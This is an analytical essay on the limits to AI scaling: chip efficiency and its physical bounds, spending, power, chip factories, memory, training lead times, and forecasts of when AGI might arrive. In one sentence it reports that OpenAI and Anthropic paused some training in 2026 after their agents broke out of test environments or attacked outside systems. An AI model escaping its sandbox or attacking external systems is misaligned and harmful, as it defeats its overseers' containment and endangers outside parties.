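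Dettmers's own research shows how a model can improve without better chips. In 2024 he took a small model with 8 billion parameters that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. He noticed that it kept misspelling the names of functions it tried to look up. Matching each misspelled name to the nearest real one raised its score to 7%, and making sure it closed its commands properly raised it to 14%. Similar fixes brought it to 24%, about level with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o at the time. Dettmers would probably call this filling a gap, since larger models could already do these things, and he thinks even a superintelligence could do little more than fill gaps.

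The weak point in his argument is cost. The growth rates don't support his claim that better chips used to cancel the exponential growth in resources, so that developers paid roughly linear costs for linear progress. Better chips supply only about a quarter of the growth in training compute on a log scale. Spending has been the main source since 2010, well before the supposed peak, so costs were growing exponentially all along.

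Even if Dettmers is right about chips and computing per dollar stops improving, training compute would still grow about 3.4× a year as long as budgets kept growing. To show that scaling becomes physically infeasible within two years, he would need to calculate a limit on how many chips companies can make or power, which his essay doesn't do. He also never estimates how far away AGI is, so even with a firm limit on computing, we couldn't tell whether AI will fall short of AGI.

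### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and the computing company Together AI, answered Dettmers a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his reply. State-of-the-art training runs often reach only about 20% utilization, and running a finished model often reaches less than 10%, so better software and training with 4-bit numbers could get much more out of existing chips. The models in use also lag behind the available hardware, because developers trained them on older chips and in smaller clusters than those they have since bought. Fu also argues that current models are already changing complex work, even without further gains.

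Figures from Meta support the 20%. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as saying it trained its Llama 4 Behemoth model at 390 trillion operations a second per chip, using 8-bit numbers. If the chips were H100s, which peak at about 1,980 trillion such operations a second, utilization was just under 20%. Measured against the H100's 16-bit peak, the same speed would be 39%. Utilization was therefore low partly because of the move to 8-bit numbers, which doubled the chips' theoretical maximum speed without doubling their actual speed.

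Better software can recover some of the loss. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* describes how engineers made an AMD chip run the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro 110 times as fast in 26 days without changing the hardware. The size of that improvement reflects how unoptimized the software was on the first day more than how much a well-tuned chip can still gain. Running a model also depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, so its utilization is unlikely to approach 100%.

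If engineers tripled training utilization to 60% and 4-bit training doubled the speed again, the sixfold gain would equal about 13 months of growth at 5× a year. That is enough to make Dettmers's deadline too early, but the gains Fu describes are also one-off, because developers can't put the same idle capacity to use twice.

Dettmers treats 4-bit numbers as a feature that Nvidia has already added, while Fu treats them as one that developers have hardly used. Both descriptions were fair at the end of 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro has since come out with a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit parameters, according to SemiAnalysis, so developers are now using the feature.

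Fu's point that models lag behind chips also holds up. Based on Epoch AI's sales figures, the GB200 and GB300 together rose from about 20% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later. A model released in late 2025 would mostly have been trained on earlier chips, so Dettmers was too quick to read Google's latest Gemini model as a possible sign of a plateau.

Dettmers and Fu debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* in January 2026, and they differed less about AI than the titles of their pieces suggest. Fu said that agents could already help write the low-level code that runs graphics chips, which he considered about the hardest kind of programming. Dettmers told listeners to use agents or be left behind. Both thought the value of AI would come from how widely people used it. They mainly disagreed about how much more performance engineers could get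 from the hardware.

### Testing the deadline

Dettmers's estimate that scaling has one or two years left puts its end between December 2026 and December 2027. Scaling has so far shown no sign of stopping early. The best scores on the Capabilities Index kept rising through the summer of 2026, at a pace Epoch AI had found to be almost twice that of the years before April 2024.

But we can learn little about chips from this, because companies achieved much of the progress by buying more of them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Anthropic's spending on computing was growing 4× a year and came close to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Someone who believed that chips had stopped improving in 2018 could accept all of these results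 and attribute them to higher spending.

There is less evidence about the hardware itself. Epoch AI's series on computing per dollar ends in 2025. The best evidence for 2026 is that the world's capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing speed, because memory and the links between chips improved. Dettmers's prediction that rack-level gains would run out in 2026 or 2027 already allowed for faster memory, so only the improvement in links counts against it.

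A result from November 2026 fits his scepticism better. Epoch AI, a small research organisation, tested six models on samples of its staff's ordinary work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, even though scaling had continued and the six included the two highest scorers on its Capabilities Index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The limit for present transistors

If chips have not peaked, how far can they go? Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, tried to calculate the most operations per joule that a processor could perform with today's kind of transistor, known as CMOS. Their model has one term for switching transistors and another for charging the wires between them:

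*energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)*

They assumed 4-bit numbers and a temperature of 300 kelvin (27°C), and gave each quantity a range of values that engineers might eventually reach.

| Quantity | Range at the limit |
|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per operation, and wires charged | 30 to 3,000 |
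| Capacitance of wires | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre |
| Average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

Some of these values are far from those of current chips, whose wires have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre and average perhaps 240 nanometres per transistor, and which run at about 0.7 volts. The minimum of 30 switches comes from the simplest 4-bit multiplier, which needs roughly 300 transistors, about a tenth of which switch at any moment.

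If every range is set to its midpoint on a log scale, switching uses 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which gives about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew thousands of random combinations from the ranges. Their central estimate was about half as high, 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because a high energy value for either term is enough to greatly reduce the number of operations per joule.

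Comparing this limit with a real chip requires converting it from 4-bit to 16-bit operations. Doubling the length of the numbers quadruples the circuitry in a simple multiplier, so a 16-bit operation should take 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one. That lowers the limit to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, so anything from 40-fold to 1,000-fold would be unsurprising.

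At the 40% annual growth rate reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), a 207-fold gain takes about 16 years. Since the H100 went on sale in 2022, chips would reach the limit around 2038. With the slower doubling time of 2.7 years that Ho and colleagues cite, it would take 21 years. By October 2024, Meta's MTIA chip was already performing 2.1 × 10¹² operations per joule, which leaves room for a further gain of about 140-fold.

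Dettmers could reasonably object that the estimate leaves out his main concern. Ho and colleagues wanted an upper bound, so they included the short wires inside the arithmetic unit but not the movement of data over longer distances to and from memory. If memory doesn't become more efficient at the same pace, real programs will gain much less than 207-fold. However, the calculation also excludes several technologies that might exceed the limit, including optical links and chips that compute inside their memory.

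A limit on energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if manufacturers gave chips away, computing would become only 11 times cheaper, because the electricity bill would remain. With a 207-fold gain in efficiency as well, computing per dollar could improve at most about 2,300-fold at current electricity prices. At a growth rate of 49% a year, that would take 19 years.

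This matters for AGI because of how much training it allows. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which serves Anthropic, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and has the computing power of some 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. In 100 days at 40% utilization, it could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations, five times as many as were used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list. With chips at the estimated limit, the same site could use the same power to train a model with 1,000 times Grok 4's compute. Present transistors could therefore take AI far beyond its present scale, provided that memory keeps up.

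### Landauer's bound

Other kinds of device might go further, up to a bound that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Erasing a bit reduces two possible states, 0 and 1, to one known state, and the device has to release the lost disorder as heat. The minimum heat is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At 300 kelvin this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

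Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, turns this into a limit on arithmetic. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it erases at least 8. With a little more for intermediate steps, call it 10:

*3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per operation = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule*

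Forethought assumes that today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, which is 3 million times, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, below the physical limit. An H100 performs only about 2.8 × 10¹² operations per joule on 8-bit numbers, which makes the gap 7 orders of magnitude.

This Landauer bound is about 25,000 times higher than the one for present transistors, once both refer to 8-bit numbers. Most of the difference comes from two practical problems. Heat would randomly flip a switch that used only Landauer's minimum energy. Ho and colleagues give a range for the energy a reliable switch needs, and the middle of that range is 60 times the minimum. A real multiplier also erases information at every gate. An 8-bit one might need 1,200 switches, while Forethought allows for 10 erasures, which adds another factor of 120. The wires and the spread of the estimates account for the remaining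 factor of three or four. No engineer knows how to avoid this extra energy use in an ordinary chip, so Landauer's bound is better read as a limit on what physics permits than as a target.

Reversible computing could in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum, the least energy needed to erase a bit. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and gives one. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so the gate has destroyed information. A reversible gate keeps enough information for the calculation to run backwards. Because it erases nothing, Landauer's minimum doesn't apply.

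To benefit, the circuit also has to recover the energy stored in its transistors and wires, which present chips turn into heat. It can do this by changing voltages gradually. The loss is roughly proportional to the speed, so a circuit that runs ten times slower wastes about a tenth as much energy per operation, but ten times as many circuits are needed to do the same work in the same time. Electricity now costs about a tenth as much as the hardware, so the extra circuits would cost far more than the electricity they saved. Ho and colleagues add that designers would have to rework their chips substantially to keep the signals synchronized. Reversible computing would become economical only if chips became very cheap compared with power.

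### The brain's 20 watts

People often cite the human brain's power use, about 20 watts, as evidence that computers have a long way to go. Forethought estimates that a lifetime of human learning takes 10²⁴ operations, which over 30 years at 20 watts is about 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. An H100 at peak speed would take 32 years to perform as many operations and would draw 700 watts, 35 times as much power as the brain.

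The efficiency limit for present transistors, 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, is nearly six times the brain's efficiency by this estimate. A chip at that limit could match the H100's speed on less than 4 watts. The comparison with the brain is rough, because estimates of the brain's computing rate differ by several orders of magnitude.

To support his case, Dettmers argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, since a pregnant woman could not take in enough food to feed two larger brains, and that computers are close to a similar limit. But a data centre's energy supply isn't limited by what one body can digest, and the 1.1 gigawatts at New Carlisle would power 55 million brains at 20 watts each.

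Grok 4's training took about 500 times the 10²⁴ operations estimated for a human lifetime of learning, yet Grok 4 is not AGI. If the estimate for the brain is even roughly right, AI needs better methods or better data, and limits on chips don't prevent either.

### Forethought's estimate of the room left

Forethought applied the same kind of reasoning to all the sources of effective compute. For software, it assumed in March 2025, well before OpenAI released a model called GPT-6, that a future model of that name would take 10²⁹ operations to train, 5 orders of magnitude more than human learning. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, software could improve by those 5 orders before matching the brain. Forethought added another 4 to 10 orders because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible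 algorithm. The midpoint of the total was 12 orders.

One estimate of how far chip production could grow starts from AI using 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply perhaps 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI about 5 orders of magnitude more energy. Capturing all of the sun's output in space would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

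| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude | Assumed yearly growth | Years to use it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 3× | 25 |
| Chip efficiency, present transistors | 2.3 | 1.4× | 16 |
| Chip efficiency, up to Landauer's bound | 6.5 | 1.4× | 44 |
| Chip production, energy from Earth | 5 | 2× | 17 |

The last two columns are simple extrapolations and are not from Forethought's note. They extend the commonly estimated rate of algorithmic progress and Epoch AI's rate of improvement in chip efficiency. The production figures are based on the assumption that AI's energy use doubles every year, the rate that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports for the power needed to train frontier models.

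The software estimate is the largest and the least certain. If a human-level system took only as much training as Grok 4, it would be less than 3 orders of magnitude behind the brain instead of 5, and the total room for improvement would shrink to about 10 orders of magnitude. The extra 4 to 10 orders for surpassing the brain are largely guesswork, and Forethought calls the whole note rough. The production estimate has a firmer basis in physics, but a 3,000-fold increase in energy supply would require capturing roughly half of all the sunlight that reaches the ground.

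One of Dettmers's claims is that digital computing is close to its physical limits. These estimates, the best available, indicate that it isn't, even with present transistors.

### Why a distant limit doesn't mean fast progress

We can't infer how quickly chips will improve from how far they are from physical limits. Clock rates stalled in 2004 because of heat, when transistors were still orders of magnitude above Landauer's bound. Forethought itself says that progress could slow long before any physical limit, because each further gain takes more work.

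Chip industry plans suggest that progress towards the physical limits could be slow. Ho and colleagues cite a 2022 international industry roadmap, which projects that transistor gate spacing will shrink from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. It also projects a voltage of 0.6 volts and no fall in wire capacitance per unit length, which has hardly changed since 2007. If wires shorten in proportion to gate spacing, the energy needed to charge them would fall only 1.7-fold in 15 years, compared with the 200-fold improvement that physics seems to allow.

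TSMC's plans are more encouraging. It promises to cut power use by up to 30% between N2 and A14, which are about three years apart. The full 30% would improve efficiency by 13% a year. At that rate, a 207-fold gain would take 45 years, compared with 16 years if recent growth continued. Chip designers can improve efficiency further, as they have before, but they have already used up most of the gain from computing with shorter numbers. If efficiency grows by 13% a year and developers still want five times as much training compute, nearly all of the increase will have to come from more chips and more electricity.

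## Spending, power and factories as limits on computing

Since about 2010, developers have relied on buying more chips, and how long they can continue depends on money, power plants, chip factories and memory.

### How training compute outgrew Moore's Law

Before 2010, training compute grew about as fast as chips improved. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022 that it had doubled roughly every 20 months, which is about 1.5× a year. Since 2010 it has grown about 4.4× a year, and compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020. Over ten years, compute increases 58-fold at 1.5× a year and 2.7 million-fold at 4.4×.

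Developers made up the difference by using more chips and running them for longer. Training compute now grows 5× a year. Improvements in computing per dollar contribute a factor of 1.49 and longer training a factor of about 1.4, which leaves a factor of 2.4 for bigger clusters. On a log scale, bigger clusters account for 54% of the growth, better chips for 25% and longer training for 21%.

The chip industry hasn't expanded that fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but has grown only 2.5× a year since. The largest training runs have therefore grown twice as fast as chip sales. Longer training explains part of the gap, and developers have to cover the rest by devoting a growing share of the world's AI chips to their largest runs. That share can't rise forever. Once it stops rising and runs stop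 getting longer, training compute will grow about 2.5× a year even if spending keeps climbing.

### Capital

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta buy much of the world's AI hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 at more than $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. That is about three times what they spent two years earlier, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026), and most of it is going to AI.

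The rating agency Moody's expects these four, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, up from about $800 billion in 2026. JPMorgan counts all capital spending related to AI and expects it almost to double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, then level off in 2028, as the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (2026) reports. So spending might grow by 25% to nearly 100% in 2027. If computing per dollar keeps improving at its recent rate, the amount of computing purchased would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 3.

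The companies can no longer pay for this out of earnings, so they are borrowing more. The six that Moody's follows generated $644 billion after dividends in the year to June 2026, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) found that five of them spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in, and that only Microsoft's operations covered its spending. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre owners to announce a spending cut within six months.

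Moody's sees little risk of spending cuts in 2027 because the companies have already committed much of the money, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings* (2026). After that, the size of the economy starts to matter. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) puts the forecast 2027 spending of five American companies at 2.8% of GDP. If spending then kept growing 84% a year, it would reach 17% of today's GDP by 2030. Investors would be unlikely to pay that much unless AI were already doing a large part of the economy's work.

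### Electric power

The largest AI data centres draw about a gigawatt, and companies can build one in about two years, but connecting it to the grid can take longer. According to Key4biz, the wait is years in Northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs, so several American projects plan to generate their own electricity. Key4biz also interprets the American midterm elections of November 2026 as a sign that voters want stricter rules on data centres.

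Slower transistor scaling makes the power problem worse. If the total computing power of new chips grows 2.5× a year while their energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, the electricity needed for each year's new chips grows 1.8× a year. If efficiency improved by only 13% a year, the rate that TSMC's plans suggest, electricity demand from new chips would grow 2.2× a year.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in 2025 that AI chips would use more than 4% of American electricity by 2028 even if chip sales stopped growing. Sales have grown a lot since, so the share will probably be higher. A tenfold increase in the chips' power use would bring their share above 40%, which he considered possible with many new power plants. If power use grew 1.8× a year, it would increase tenfold in about four years, and at 2.2× a year it would do so in less than three. On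 these figures, electricity would become a severe constraint in the early 2030s, and somewhat sooner if chips stopped getting much more efficient.

### Factories and memory

*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 TSMC was short of capacity for its 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes and for CoWoS, the packaging step that joins the compute dies to their memory.

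Packaging capacity is growing quickly, although estimates differ. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (2026) gives over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's figures of 130,000 and 200,000. Capacity would therefore grow 1.5× to 2.1× over the year. If a given area of silicon also kept getting 1.39× faster each year, packaging would allow the supply of computing to grow 2.1× to 3×, about the present pace. If transistor density rose only 6% a year, the range would fall to 1.8× to 2.5×.

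Shortages also raise prices. TSMC is considering increases of up to 20% for packaging and 5% to 10% for its most advanced wafers, according to Tom's Hardware. The amount of computing a dollar buys could therefore grow more slowly than chip performance.

Wafers will probably become a tighter limit later in the decade. In 2025 AI used a small part of TSMC's advanced capacity (one estimate was 5% to 10%), so AI companies could take over production lines that were making phone chips. Todd thought TSMC could comfortably make five times as many AI chips, but fifty times as many would be a huge challenge, because its total wafer capacity had been growing only about 10% a year. If the supply of computing is to grow 2.5× a year while silicon gets 1.39× faster each year, TSMC has to devote 1.8× as much silicon to AI each year. At that rate, it would use up the fivefold increase around the end of 2027.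 New factories would then have to supply most of the growth.

A shortage of memory is already holding spending back. Sean Hwang of Moody's said at a briefing in December 2026 that Samsung and SK hynix, two of the main suppliers, had been unable all year to deliver as much high-bandwidth and server memory as the big data-centre owners wanted. The owners would otherwise have invested more, he said. Key4biz reports that customers have already booked nearly all the memory for AI systems that suppliers will make in 2027 and 2028.

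Neither source estimates how fast memory production can grow, but the makers' profits show how scarce memory is. The Korea Times reports a forecast that Samsung and SK hynix will earn nearly 200 trillion won ($152 billion) in operating profit in 2027 even if AI investment slows, compared with less than 50 trillion won in 2025. Some of the growth in capital spending is thus going toward higher memory prices, so the dollar figures overstate the increase in computing power.

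### Training time

A developer can also get more compute from the same chips by training for longer, but a long run ties the model to old technology. Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date. Starting a month earlier adds a month of computing, but the developer has to begin with older chips and methods. If these improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, a run of *T* years yields effective compute in proportion to:

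*T × e^(−gT)*

This is largest when *T* = 1/*g*. With computing per dollar improving 1.49× a year and algorithms 3×, *g* is ln 4.5, or 1.5, so the best run length is about eight months. Nesov assumes that frontier runs last 3.5 months. Lengthening them by 1.4× a year would bring them to eight months in two and a half years, after which further lengthening would be counterproductive.

If computing per dollar stopped improving, the best length for a training run would rise to 11 months. Developers could recover a little of what they lost from the end of Moore's Law by training for longer, but less than this formula suggests, because they can already improve their methods during a run.

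### Lead times

All these constraints allow further growth, but building more capacity takes time. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that this delay will slow AI down well before any of these limits is reached. It reasoned that a thousandfold increase in computing would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. Investors will therefore prefer to scale up about tenfold at a time, releasing a product after each step to see whether it makes money. As the steps get bigger, the lead time between planning a model and releasing it grows.

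| What a developer has to do | Size of its investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
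| Pay for a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI concludes that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to lead times. It estimates that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing in 2025 and that this stock was growing 2.2× a year. On that trend, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

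The size of this delay is uncertain. $1 trillion is 1.8 orders of magnitude more than $15 billion, so adding one year of delay for each order of magnitude would give about 2032. Epoch AI gets 2035 by letting delays accumulate as the scale grows. It also says lead times might increase by only four months for each tenfold step, "instead of 8 months", but elsewhere it uses a year.

The premise that investors wait for results also looks weaker than it did, because five of the largest companies are paying for the next step before they know what the last one earned. In mid-2026 they had $2.8 trillion of commitments that Moody's mostly leaves out of their debt, including about $1 trillion for data-centre leases that hadn't yet begun.

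Some projects have also gone faster than expected. The company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one or two years was normal. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site, planned at over 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. But Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, as Fitzgerald notes. Lead times are long, but companies can avoid much of the slowdown by committing money early.

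Epoch AI's argument applies to a company's total computing capacity. The company can still keep its largest training runs growing for a while by taking chips from other uses, including the experiments researchers need to find better algorithms. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that this could keep those runs growing 5× a year for another one or two years.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Epoch AI had been more optimistic a year before it published the lead-time argument. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) examined whether power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (the delays that limit how fast a single training run can proceed) would allow training compute to keep growing about 4× a year. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030.

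Training compute has so far grown 5× a year, fast enough to keep up with this forecast. A run of the forecast size would take 400 times the compute of Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and is still the largest known run. Reaching that size by the end of 2030 requires growth of only 3× a year from Grok 4's release.

The hardware to train a model with ten times Grok 4's compute already exists. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the most of any known site. In 100 days at 40% utilization, it could perform 5 × 10²⁷ operations. That is almost exactly the size the largest training run would reach at the end of 2026 if training compute grew 5× a year.

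After that, single sites fall behind the trend. Hyperion's planned 3.7 million H100-equivalents would perform 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, less than half of what growth of 5× a year would require in January 2028. That would still be ahead of the 3× a year needed to reach the 2030 figure. To keep up with 5× growth, a developer would have to combine several sites, train for longer or store numbers with fewer bits.

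A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days would take about 58 million H100-equivalents. At the average price of computing at the end of 2025, the chips would cost about $660 billion. They would cost $110 billion if computing per dollar grew 49% a year until mid-2030, and $250 billion if it grew 24% a year. Buildings, networks and power equipment would roughly double each figure. The optimistic forecast for 2030 therefore depends on computing continuing to get cheaper, because few companies could spend more than a trillion dollars on the machines for one run.

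Data could become scarce earlier. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) calculates that a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP could use about 400 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) if, as is now common, the model saved computation by activating only a small part of its network at a time. Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before filtering. Developers can repeat good text about five times with little loss, so the shortage would make such a run harder without preventing it.

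OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 after their agents broke out of test environments or attacked outside systems. They did so for safety reasons, not because they had run out of chips, power or money.

### If spending stops growing

If JPMorgan is right that spending will level off in 2028, each year's budget would still buy 1.49 times as much computing as the previous year's, provided chips keep improving at the recent rate. The total installed computing would grow faster than this at first, because companies would retire few old chips compared with the number of new ones they buy.

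The table below gives the installed stock of computing as a multiple of its size when spending stopped growing, assuming that companies scrap chips after five years and that purchases of computing had been growing 2.5× a year until then.

| Years after spending levels off | Chips stop improving | Computing per dollar grows 1.24× a year | Computing per dollar grows 1.49× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
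| 1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 12 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 18 | 86 |

If budgets stayed flat and chips stopped improving, the stock of computing power would triple in four years and then stay constant, because each year's purchases would only replace the chips that companies scrapped. If chips kept improving, the stock would keep growing at the same rate as their price-performance. Better chips now account for a quarter of the growth in training compute, but if budgets were flat and training runs couldn't get longer, almost all of the growth would have to come from better chips.

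Nesov applied this to the largest training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. He expected the leading system of 2026 to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips and about 160 times the speed of GPT-4's, or growth of 3.55× a year. Cost would grow 2.35× a year, from about $25 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considered the 2028 figure barely plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach unless AI had become far more capable by then.

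By 2028, training systems would be about 2,000 times as fast as in 2022. If budgets then stayed flat and computing per dollar grew 1.4× a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until 2050. The date would be 2047 if computing per dollar grew 1.49× a year, and 2063 if it grew 1.24×.

Readers of Nesov's essay raised two objections that would bring his date of 2050 forward. The first was that Nvidia would have to cut its profit margins if demand stopped growing, which would make computing cheaper. Nesov replied that even eliminating all the avoidable margin would reduce the cost of a system by at most 60% and save less than three years. The second objection was that budgets would probably keep growing a little. Nesov accepted that growth of 10% a year would move the date to about 2045.

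Another objection is that a plateau in chip sales might also slow the research that improves price-performance, which would make the outlook worse. Nesov answered that nobody can say this far ahead what will keep a trend going, and that price-performance has kept improving after many of its earlier causes ended. This is a fair reason to use the trend as a starting point, but the trend has never been tested by a long plateau in spending on AI chips.

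### AGI by 2030 or much later

Todd concludes from such limits that AGI will probably either come by about 2030 or take much longer. Developers are most likely to discover it while their computing and research effort are growing fastest. He expects money, power and chips to become harder to find between 2028 and 2032. The supply of researchers is limited too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025, and the field can't repeat that tenfold growth many times. He gives the two outcomes roughly even odds, though his estimate varies between 30% and 80% "depending on the day".

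The reasoning is easier to check as a formula. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, so a forecaster can spread the probability over many orders of magnitude:

*chance of AGI in a given year ≈ probability per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude gained that year*

Suppose, for illustration, that each order of magnitude carries a 10% chance.

| Spending | Computing per dollar | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Chance of AGI per year |
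|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4× | 1.49× | 3× | 15× | 12% |
| flat | 1.49× | 3× | 4.5× | 6.5% |
| flat | flat | 3× | 3× | 4.8% |
| flat | 1.49× | 1.5× | 2.2× | 3.5% |
| flat | flat | 1.5× | 1.5× | 1.8% |

A spending plateau alone would roughly halve the yearly chance of AGI arriving, which is far too small a drop to mean that AGI would come "much later". The chance would fall much further only if algorithmic progress also slowed. Todd expects that slowdown because researchers would have less additional computing for experiments and because each discovery makes the next one harder.

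He overstates the effect in one of his figures. He writes that if computing and algorithmic efficiency each grew 50% a year instead of tripling, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5. But the two together would then grow 2.25× a year, and the leap would take about seven years. The figure of 14 is right only if their combined growth is 50% a year.

One commenter on Nesov's essay argued that a sharp slowdown in computing by 2029 wouldn't obviously slow AI progress until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use the computing they have just bought. The chance of AGI arriving in a given year would then stay close to its present level for a few more years.

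The best objection to a plateau is that AI revenue could pay for further growth. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies in mid-2026, and none planned to cut their AI budgets. But revenue would have to grow very fast. According to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!* (2026), capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose 93% in the first nine months of 2026, while cash from their operations rose 24%. Their capital spending, at about $497 billion, now almost equals their operating cash, at about $498 billion, so they can't keep nearly doubling their spending unless their income grows much faster or they borrow heavily.

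Nesov allows for this objection, since he predicts a slowdown only if AI is not a transformative commercial success by about 2029. If revenue grew enough to pay for trillion-dollar clusters, AI would probably be doing so much valuable work that, by some definitions, AGI would already have arrived.

In a middle case, spending grows only as fast as the companies' cash, at 24% a year. If computing per dollar still improved 1.49× a year, purchases of computing would grow 1.85× a year. With algorithms improving 3× a year, effective compute would grow about 5.5× a year, and the yearly chance in the illustration would be 7.4%. If chips stopped improving, that chance would fall to 5.7%.

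## How much progress comes from better algorithms

If spending levels off and chips stop improving, only better algorithms can keep raising effective compute. The calculations so far have assumed that algorithms make training three times as efficient every year, regardless of how fast computing power grows. But published estimates range from under 2× to 60× a year, and some of the measured gains may exist only because training runs keep getting bigger.

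### Old software on new machines

In some fields, researchers can separate the effects of software and hardware directly by running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. In 2020 Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this with SAT solvers, programs that look for true and false values that make a long logical formula true. They ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports in its review of earlier work that both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so software had contributed about as much as hardware over those two decades.

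The same review covers a comparison of solvers for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops. Between about 2001 and 2020, better hardware sped up these solvers by a factor of 20 and better algorithms by a factor of 9, for a combined speedup of 180 times. The problem is harder when some of the quantities have to be whole numbers. For those problems, algorithms contributed a factor of 50, and the combined speedup was 1,000 times. On a log scale, algorithms supplied 42% of the gain in the first case and 57% in the second.

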